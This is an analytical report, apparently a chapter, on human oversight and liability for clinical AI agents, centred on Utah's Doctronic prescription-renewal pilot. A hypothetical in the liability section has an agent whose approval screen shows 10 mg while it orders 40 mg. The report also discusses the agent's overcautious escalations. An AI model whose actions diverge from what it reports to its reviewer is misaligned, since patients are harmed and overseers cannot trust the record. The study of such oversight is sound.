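The threshold determines which cases a clinician sees, but a clinic also has to decide at which step of a task to involve her. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied this for everyday computer tasks. They noticed that people who find an error at the end usually trace it back to its source, correct it and redo the later steps. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of error, about 40% of runs will contain one. Checking every step avoids most of the repeated work but takes so long that people might as well do the task themselves.

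Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they minimise expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, checks at these points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. By the same reasoning, it would be better to check early that a renewal agent has the right patient and the right blood test, since every later step depends on both.

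However, saving time is the wrong goal for some clinical steps. The model assumes people can redo faulty work, but a clinic cannot take back a tablet a patient has swallowed. So at least one check has to come before the first action that could cause lasting harm, even if a later check would be quicker on average.

### Who should receive the escalations?

The obvious person to review uncertain cases is the doctor who has authority over them, but her time is limited. If the agent in the earlier example handled 2,000 renewals instead of 1,000, it would send her 230 cases instead of 115, and she would have no more time to review them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programmers who review AI-written code. It warns that a workflow can include a reviewer who sees too little, arrives too late or has no authority to stop the work.

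*Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes a nurse-first review in which advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, would check draft notes, messages to patients and low-risk triage that follows a set protocol. A case would go to a physician if, for example, a message implied a new diagnosis, the patient's history was contradictory or the patient kept getting in touch about the same problem.

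Under the proposal, if nobody responded, the action would stop, because the AI could not place orders and no message would go to a patient without a documented human review. This would prevent unauthorised treatment, but someone would still have to watch for patients who were waiting too long.

Nurses often know whether a patient can afford a drug, read the instructions or get to the laboratory, so they may notice problems that a physician would miss. They could also save physicians a lot of work. Suppose a nurse reviews the 115 escalated renewals, passes on 95% of the 17 real cases and closes 90% of the 98 false alarms. The physician then sees about 26 cases instead of 115, but the nurse wrongly closes about one real case, which raises the total missed from three to about four. A clinic could limit this risk by sending obvious emergencies, such as a very high potassium result, directly to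 the physician.

The total amount of review would not fall, though, because the nurse would still have to look at all 115 cases and the physician would look at 26 of them again. The proposal acknowledges that this work could become invisible labour, and calls for protected time, training in how AI output goes wrong and regular audits. It is an opinion article, not based on a trial. If a clinic added the reviews to a nurse's existing duties, she would be as rushed as the doctor she was meant to relieve, and would probably miss more than one real case.

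## Prescription renewals and other actions without review of each case

Utah is testing whether an agent can renew prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each case. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a US company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. In the first phase of the state's plan, Doctronic's doctors approve every renewal. In the second, they check each one afterwards, and in the third, they check only a sample. The pilot launched in January 2026 and was still in its first phase about seven months later, so its results so far cover only renewals that needed a doctor's approval.

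### The agreement with Doctronic

State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product.

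The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. The agreement lasts 12 months, can be extended once by up to 12 more, and allows either side to end it at any time. It requires Doctronic to send the state monthly reports, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and preserves patients' right to sue.

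The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the agent authorised. This widens the accountability gap that arises when a doctor has not seen the case. The doctor is protected only if they have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider, so a doctor who phoned a patient to check a doubtful renewal might lose the protection.

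The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. The agent can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

Lisinopril is on the list, so the patient in the earlier example could use the service. She would create a free account, read a notice that she is dealing with AI, and prove her identity through an outside company. She would then photograph her pill bottle. The software reads the label, checks the name against her identity, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

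Otherwise, the agent asks why she takes lisinopril and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates. Once doctors no longer approve each case, a recommended renewal would go straight to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

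The plan handles one kind of failure poorly. If the software cannot read the label or match the name, the patient sees a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. Nobody with clinical training learns of the failure, even if she has only a week of tablets left.

### What the agent cannot see

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril last month, but it does not reliably show the patient's potassium level, so the agent may have to rely on what she says about her blood tests. If a laboratory found dangerously high potassium last week and nobody has told her, the agent could follow every step correctly and still recommend renewal.

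Critics therefore wanted the state to require access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) recommends a weaker rule. Doctronic would have to ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but patients could decline both if they gave a reason.

The Office argued that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent results, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. A strict rule would also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

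These points about access are fair, but the comparison with pharmacists is weak. An emergency refill keeps a patient supplied until someone can reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision. Even according to the memo, missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

The Office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes lisinopril, metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients who take them. Elsewhere, the memo gives kidney tests for metformin as an example of what a full record would add.

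The Office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and to require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The agent would have to ask about bleeding before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and any case with a warning sign would go to a doctor. The memo included no similar blood test rule for lisinopril or spironolactone, although both can raise potassium.

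The patient's own doctor may not learn of the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their primary care providers, although it sends its refill data to Surescripts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Renewing online may save a patient an unnecessary visit, but it may also cause her to miss a check-up at which a nurse would have found high blood pressure.

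### From every case to a sample

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The 250 refers to patients across the whole pilot, not 250 in each of the nine drug classes, which would total 2,250. Reaching 250 is not enough by itself to end phase one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety.

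Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which conflicts with the agreement. Officials also say that in phase two clinicians review cases soon after the prescription is issued, so a 10% sample would substantially weaken the review unless the parties have formally changed the plan.

In phase three, doctors would deal with about 320 to 350 of every 1,000 requests instead of all 1,000, if the agent kept escalating 28% of them as it did in the first five months. They would handle the 280 escalated requests and sample another 36 to 72 renewals. Sampling measures the agent's performance but offers little protection to individual patients. If 100 of 100,000 renewals contained a serious error, a 5% sample would include about five of them, and those five patients might have finished a month's supply before a doctor looked at their cases.

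### What the 91% and 97% measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when a patient needed new lab work. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

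Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| Agent's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalated | 280 | 193 | 87 |

Some reports instead give a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare explains is the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed a case when the first wanted more information. In the example, the second doctor would have agreed with the agent in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases, and neither doctor would have approved the other 22 or so.

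The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the agent, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

Across both kinds of decision, the doctors agreed with the agent about 85% of the time. Most requests in a service like this are routine. If "overly cautious" means the doctor would have renewed the prescription, even a program that recommended every renewal without asking any questions would have matched the doctors in about 74% of cases.

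### Why agreement is not safety

The doctors judged the renewals on the information the agent had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new drug or did not know about an abnormal test result, the doctor and the agent would agree and both be wrong. Automation bias could also raise agreement. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and were checking an agent that was usually right. Doctors in the earlier experiments tended to miss errors under these conditions.

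The State of Utah told its medical licensing board in its slides, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is evidence that the agent's judgement is not unusual, but not that it is safe, because the doctors worked from the same record.

An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. An agent that was needlessly cautious about 90 vitamin prescriptions would score worse than one that wrongly renewed ten blood thinners, if neither made any other errors. To show that the agent is safe, the state would need to compare outcomes such as bleeds and hospital admissions among its patients with those among similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

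About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. However, incident reports depend on someone connecting an injury to a renewal and telling the company or the state, and a patient who collapses from high potassium may never do so.

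The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. In its proposal, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints, so it offers little evidence about whether a drug that a patient has taken for years is still safe.

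The state also had no robust evidence of benefit after three months, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. The benefit could be large. The Office's memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem, but nobody has yet shown how much of that friction an agent can remove.

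### What 250 reviews can prove

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals, one for each of the first 250 patients, and find no serious errors. If errors are independent, the earlier formula for flawless samples gives an upper bound on the agent's true rate of serious errors, *p*, here with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%.

Finding no serious errors in 250 reviews would therefore be compatible with up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 250 reviews are too few to tell.

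The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would notice every error. In Biro's study of drafted messages, doctors caught only about a third of the errors. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, the upper bound would be about three times as high. The table shows how both bounds fall as the number of reviews that find no errors rises.

| Reviews with no serious error found | Upper bound per 100,000 if reviewers notice every error | Upper bound per 100,000 if they notice a third |
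| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 (phase one) | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 240 | 720 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 30 |

The result for any one drug would be much less certain. If each of the 250 patients renewed one of the 192 drugs on the list, there would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug. If five of them took apixaban and all five renewals were sound, the upper bound for apixaban would be 45%. Patients who renew several drugs would add renewals, but one patient's renewals are not independent, because one missed diagnosis could make all of them unsafe.

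The reviews would have to start again if the agent changed, as with any tested threshold. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. The state wrote in its published results that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution.

The agent may still be no more dangerous than a doctor. Doctors also renew prescriptions that they should stop, and the memo found no precise national data on how carefully they review each one. If doctors make serious errors in 2% of renewals, an agent with a rate of 1.2% would be an improvement. Utah would need to measure both rates to know whether the agent is safer.

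### The licensing board's request

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter with the names of 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose, have a side effect or no longer benefit from the drug.

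The state refused the next day. Officials said a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. They offered to let the board review the data and future proposals.

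The reply answered the board's concern about phase one, but a doctor's approval of every case in that phase does not justify later phases without such approval. The American College of Physicians focused on the move to those later phases in its letter to the board, and urged it to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe and effective.

The state has since addressed some of the criticism. It has started an independent review of the data, set up a joint working group with the board, removed one drug from the list and tightened the requirements on health records. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* had criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation and for publishing Doctronic's findings. In its launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI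 Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state had promised to share the pilot's findings, and it published the first results in May. The independent review is the more important change, because until then all the reviewers worked for the company whose agent they were judging.

Utah is expanding its programme before the Doctronic pilot has tested unsupervised renewal. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The state's new projects range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have signed contracts to test tools and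 report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

### Insurance for the agent

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Such a policy could pay an injured patient even if no doctor had reviewed the renewal. That protection depends on what the insurer excludes and on the company keeping the policy, which the state's agreement does not require.

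Liability insurance usually pays only what the insured party legally owes, and Doctronic used its terms of service to try to keep that amount very low. When the Office reviewed the terms in May, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced the cap, a policy worth millions might have paid only $200 to a patient with a $40,000 hospital bill.

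The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should face the same exposure as others who do. The state's slides for the board include updates to the terms "to clarify liability" in a list of improvements to the pilot. Even with better terms, the patient would have to show that the company was liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet settled whether a company in Doctronic's position is responsible in the same way as a prescribing doctor.

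### Autonomous eye screening

The automated diabetic eye screening mentioned earlier had much stronger evidence when it began. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before a patient notices any change in vision. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage in primary care clinics. A staff member photographs both eyes. Unless the images are too poor to read, the software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

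Before the authorisation, the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. They compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. The software detected about 87% of the people who had more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those who did not.

The 13% of cases missed and the 1.2% upper bound aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of people with the disease and the second is a share of all renewals. The eye trial also compared the software with a better test, so clinics know roughly how often it fails. Eye damage usually develops over years, so the next annual test may find what this one missed, whereas dangerously high potassium could seriously harm a patient in less than a week.

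Digital Diagnostics, the developer, accepts liability for the software's output and carries malpractice insurance for it, in line with the AMA's position that developers of autonomous systems should accept such liability. This promise is easier to keep because the software is used to answer one question from a standard set of photographs, and the developer can measure its error rate before selling it. Doctronic's agent, by contrast, depends on what patients remember and on records that other organisations keep. Digital Diagnostics' promise covers a wrong reading of the images but not a clinic's failure to book the specialist.

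### Letting an agent manage blood pressure

An agent that managed high blood pressure would need more authority than either system, because it would have to change a doctor's plan, whereas a renewal agent continues it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health has launched a programme called Advocate to build agents that manage cardiovascular disease.

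Suppose a patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril, and her home blood pressure readings average 152/94, which is too high. The agent might raise the dose to 20 mg, order a blood test for two weeks later and ask her to keep measuring. If her potassium rose, the agent would have to lower the dose or call a doctor. If she skipped the test, the agent would have to decide whether to keep supplying the higher dose without knowing whether that dose was safe.

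Frequent measurements would let this agent detect within days that a patient's blood pressure had fallen too far, whereas a renewal agent may not hear from her for 90 days. But errors in the measurements would also affect its decisions. If a loose cuff gave readings that were too high, the agent might keep raising the dose until she became dizzy and fell. Each increase would look reasonable to a doctor who saw only the latest readings, so reviewing a random 5% of the agent's decisions would be a poor way to find the problem. The doctor would have to review the patient's whole course of treatment.

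## Who is liable under current law and professional rules

Suppose a man with mild kidney disease takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day. His hospital's agent prepares a renewal, and the approval screen shows "Continue lisinopril 10 mg daily". His doctor approves it. The agent then orders 40 mg from the pharmacy, because it copied the dose from an old prescription. The order was visible on a second tab, which the doctor did not open. Ten days later the patient faints, breaks his hip and needs hospital treatment for damaged kidneys.

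A patient harmed by an AI agent could sue the doctor, the hospital, the developer or all three, and would have to prove something different against each. The explanations below follow general US law, which varies by state. James Hennessy, a life sciences lawyer, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that there is not yet enough case law to show how courts will treat harm from agents.

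### The claim against the doctor

Malpractice is a form of negligence. The patient must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. The duty and the loss are obvious here, so the dispute would be about whether the doctor met the standard of care and whether her conduct caused the injury.

Expert witnesses, usually doctors in the same field, tell the jury what the standard of care requires. The patient's expert might testify that a careful doctor reads the order itself, because that is what the pharmacy receives. The doctor's expert might reply that most colleagues approve routine renewals from the summary and trust the software to send what it displays. Both positions are plausible because the profession has no settled standard for reviewing an agent's work.

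Research on automation bias could help either side. Doctors in Biro's study of drafted messages missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so the defence could argue that a doctor who missed an error did no worse than her peers. But a court can find a common habit careless, and the patient could cite the same research as evidence that doctors should have known about the risk.

To prove causation, the patient must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. That is easy if one click would have revealed "40 mg". It would be harder if the summary had also shown 40 mg and the old prescription made this dose look right. If careful reviewers caught such errors only a third of the time, the patient would probably fail to prove causation, even if the doctor had barely glanced at the screen.

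### Mock-jury experiments

A doctor can also face a claim for rejecting correct advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied both accepting and rejecting AI advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a short account in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI system and the patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

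Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care looked more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has some reason to follow the software, which could reinforce automation bias.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues made a larger set of comparisons. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had not used AI, others that an AI system had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the approximate share of each group who sided with the patient.

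| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist's defence gained little or nothing when the AI had missed the same problem, but was clearly weaker when the AI had caught it. Telling some participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient from 73% to about half in the brain bleed case, but had a much smaller effect in the cancer case. A hospital that measures its AI's error rates may therefore be collecting evidence that could help its doctors in court.

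These percentages do not predict how often patients would win. Participants decided alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. If 73% of individuals favoured the patient, about 92% of randomly drawn twelve-person juries would start with a majority for him, but only about 2% would start unanimously on his side. Verdicts would therefore depend heavily on deliberation. Most malpractice claims also end without a verdict.

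In both experiments, the AI gave advice. In the lisinopril case, the doctor agreed with what the screen displayed, but the agent did something else. Jurors might well blame her less than a radiologist who overruled a correct warning, but no experiment described here tested that.

### The claim against the hospital

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. If a hospital employs the doctor, the patient has to prove only that the doctor was negligent, and the hospital must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, so this claim is harder to make against their hospitals. Some states still allow it if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for the hospital.

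A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, but an AI agent is not a person and so does not count as an employee. If a jury decided that the doctor had behaved reasonably and only the software had gone wrong, the patient would need to show that the hospital itself was careless.

Many states recognise such a claim. Hospitals have their own duties, such as providing safe equipment and enforcing sensible procedures. The patient's lawyers would ask whether the hospital had tested the agent before use, who had decided to put the order on a second tab, and how many renewals the hospital expected the doctor to review in an hour. The most damaging evidence would be an earlier complaint that an order had not matched its summary, because a hospital that had received one and changed nothing would find it hard to blame the doctor.

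Hospitals already expect to bear much of the cost. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, said that health care providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said liability is less clear when an agent acts more independently and clinicians may not know why it made a decision.

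### The claim against the developer

The patient could sue the developer for negligence or product liability. US law recognises three main kinds of product defect: manufacturing errors, dangerous designs and inadequate warnings. A design defect claim fits this case best. The patient would argue that a reasonable alternative was available, such as a simple program that compared the order with the approved dose and blocked any mismatch.

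Product liability concerns the condition of the product, so in principle the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But courts in many states judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking whether the developer behaved reasonably.

The developer might argue in its defence that its software is a service and not a product, a question on which US courts have disagreed. It might also blame the doctor for approving the order without reading it, or the hospital for hiding the order on a second tab. Against a claim of inadequate warnings, it could rely on a rule that lets makers of drugs and devices warn the doctor instead of the patient. That defence might work if the manual told doctors to check every order, but it would be weak against a claim that a safer design would have blocked the order.

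The patient also needs evidence of what went wrong inside the system. The fault could lie in the developer's instructions to the agent, the underlying language model or the connection to the hospital's records. Other companies may have supplied the last two. Without records of what the agent read and did, even a good expert might be unable to locate the fault.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

A related 2023 Alabama Supreme Court case shows how a court can treat a contract that leaves medical decisions to doctors, although the software involved was much simpler than an agent.

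Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015, according to the judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia). His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic, Isaac Health, used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Its staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. Employees there entered the measurements into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

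The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. Jeffrey Saylor, one of the two doctors who owned the clinic, had read the electrocardiogram and reviewed the report, but he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. At a follow-up visit in September, a nurse practitioner told Sampson to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. His mother said the nurse practitioner also told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

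His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld part of that decision and reversed the rest:

| Claim | Supreme Court's ruling | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Claim stays closed | The alleged errors were in medical care, which was the clinic's task |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Claim revived | There was evidence that Sampson had relied partly on HeartWise's website |
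| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Claim revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud by the clinic | Claim stays closed | No evidence suggested that its waiting-room advertising had changed his decision |

Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court used the licence to determine who was responsible for each task. HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The doctors had to interpret the scans, make the diagnosis and decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Alicia Sampson had accused HeartWise of failing at the doctors' tasks, but had not alleged that it entered the data wrongly or that the software used inaccurate criteria.

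Her cardiology expert testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he was not criticising HeartWise. The court also gave a reason specific to Alabama. A state statute governs claims about medical treatment, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

The court sent the HeartWise case back to the trial court without finding anyone liable. It accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated correct data entry and accurate criteria as HeartWise's responsibility. The fraud claim also survived, so HeartWise could still have lost at trial. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) therefore overstates the effect of the licence clause when it reports that the developer was not held liable because the licence left final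 medical decisions to doctors.

A similar clause would probably give the developer in the lisinopril case less protection. The developer's agent chose the dose and sent the order, so the patient could allege a mistake in a task that the developer's own software performed. He would have to make that allegation clearly and find an expert to support it, which Alicia Sampson did not do. The ruling also binds only Alabama's courts.

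### Contracts between hospitals and vendors

Contracts can also determine who pays after a patient wins a claim. An indemnity clause requires one company to reimburse the other for certain claims, while a liability cap limits how much one company can recover from the other. These clauses normally do not bind the patient, who did not sign the contract.

Suppose a jury awards the patient $600,000 and puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the hospital. Some states would let him collect the full amount from the hospital, which could then seek the developer's share of $420,000. If their contract capped the developer's payments at one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital would end up paying $450,000, although its share of the fault was only $180,000.

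If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer against any claim arising from clinical use of the agent, it might have to pay the whole $600,000, or reimburse the developer for anything the developer paid the patient. Even a generous indemnity from the vendor is worth little to the hospital if the vendor is a small start-up without insurance.

Anderson told Tanner that many health systems are in a "standoff" with the leading AI laboratories over who will control agents and be responsible for them. A hospital that accepts responsibility for an agent whose instructions it cannot change takes on a risk it has little power to reduce.

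### Professional discipline

A licensing body decides whether a clinician is fit to practise, separately from any claim for compensation, and can act even if no patient was injured. Depending on its rules, it may issue a warning, restrict the clinician's work, or suspend or remove the licence. It cannot normally discipline a software developer, because the developer has no medical licence.

Hennessy told Managed Healthcare Executive that US physicians remain accountable to state medical boards when they use AI, because the law still allows only licensed professionals to provide medical services. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 guidance that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed the AI's advice. The guidance does not bind individual boards, and Utah has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber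 on Doctronic's prescription renewals.

The doctor in the lisinopril case could therefore face an investigation even if the patient never sued. She would probably not lose her licence over one unopened tab. A board might treat the case more seriously if the record system's timestamps showed that she had approved hundreds of orders in three seconds each.

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) sets standards for doctors, and its prescribing guidance makes them responsible for the prescriptions they sign. Under its delegation rules, a doctor who delegates a task to a suitable colleague is accountable for the decision to delegate, but not for everything the colleague then does. Those rules would not reduce the accountability of a doctor who relied on an AI agent, because an agent, unlike a colleague, cannot be held accountable.

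A tribunal hearing a case decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired. A doctor who admitted the mistake and changed how she reviewed orders would be less likely to be found impaired than one who blamed the software.

Nursing codes are more detailed on delegation. The UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council requires nurses to delegate only tasks that the other person is competent to do, to make sure that person is adequately supervised, and to confirm that the result meets the required standard. US guidelines from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing use five "rights": the right task, circumstance, person, directions and supervision.

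These rules also assume that the delegate is a person and that the nurse had some choice. In one example from El Arab's review, an agent phones patients before procedures and a nurse signs off every call. The nurse probably did not select the agent, could not test it, and may not be able to refuse to use it. Calling this delegation would make her accountable for the hospital's decision to use the agent. It is fair to ask her how she checked each call, but the hospital's managers should have to explain why they trusted the agent to make the calls.

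### Which rules on oversight are in force?

Liability and discipline mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Regulators also set requirements in advance, but several of the rules most relevant to agents are still proposals or do not apply yet.

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| US medical device law | In force |
| FDA framework for generative AI devices | Under discussion; comments closed on 19 October |
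| EU AI Act duties for high-risk medical devices | Delayed until 2 August 2028 |
| Revised EU product liability rules | Due on 9 December 2026; some countries are late |
| UK medical device and product liability law | In force, but written before modern AI |

### US device rules and the FDA's consultation

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support tools from that definition if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An agent that sends prescriptions would be hard to fit into that exclusion. Many administrative agents fall outside the FDA's authority, even though a mistake in prior authorisation can delay treatment.

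US device law does not generally require a clinician to approve every output. The FDA assesses a device for its intended use, which can be autonomous, as with the eye screening software it authorised in 2018. If a developer tells the FDA that a physician will review each order, that review becomes part of the case for the device's safety. But the FDA does not normally regulate how physicians practise medicine, so it has little power over how carefully they review the orders.

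On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper asks 26 questions, some of them about agents. The agency invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It therefore imposes no new duties on hospitals or developers.

The proposed framework would judge risk on two scales, according to Covington (2026). The first is how strongly the software directs the user towards an action, or whether it acts by itself. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives examples from both ends of the first scale, with a health risk score at the informational end and prescribing medication at the autonomous end.

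This approach is better than asking only whether a human is in the loop. An agent that shows a doctor one recommended dose and a large "approve" button strongly steers her, even though the final decision is hers. Under the framework, that agent could count as riskier than one that shows her a list of test results.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This might suit software that changes often, but it would expose some patients to errors that earlier testing could have found. Bettelheim reports that the trade group AdvaMed wants the agency to keep its current approach to evaluation and avoid imposing monitoring duties that are out of proportion to a product's risk.

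Another idea is that when a device maker builds an agent on another company's language model, the model's developer could submit a file about the model to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker itself would still have to show that the agent is safe and effective.

### The EU AI Act

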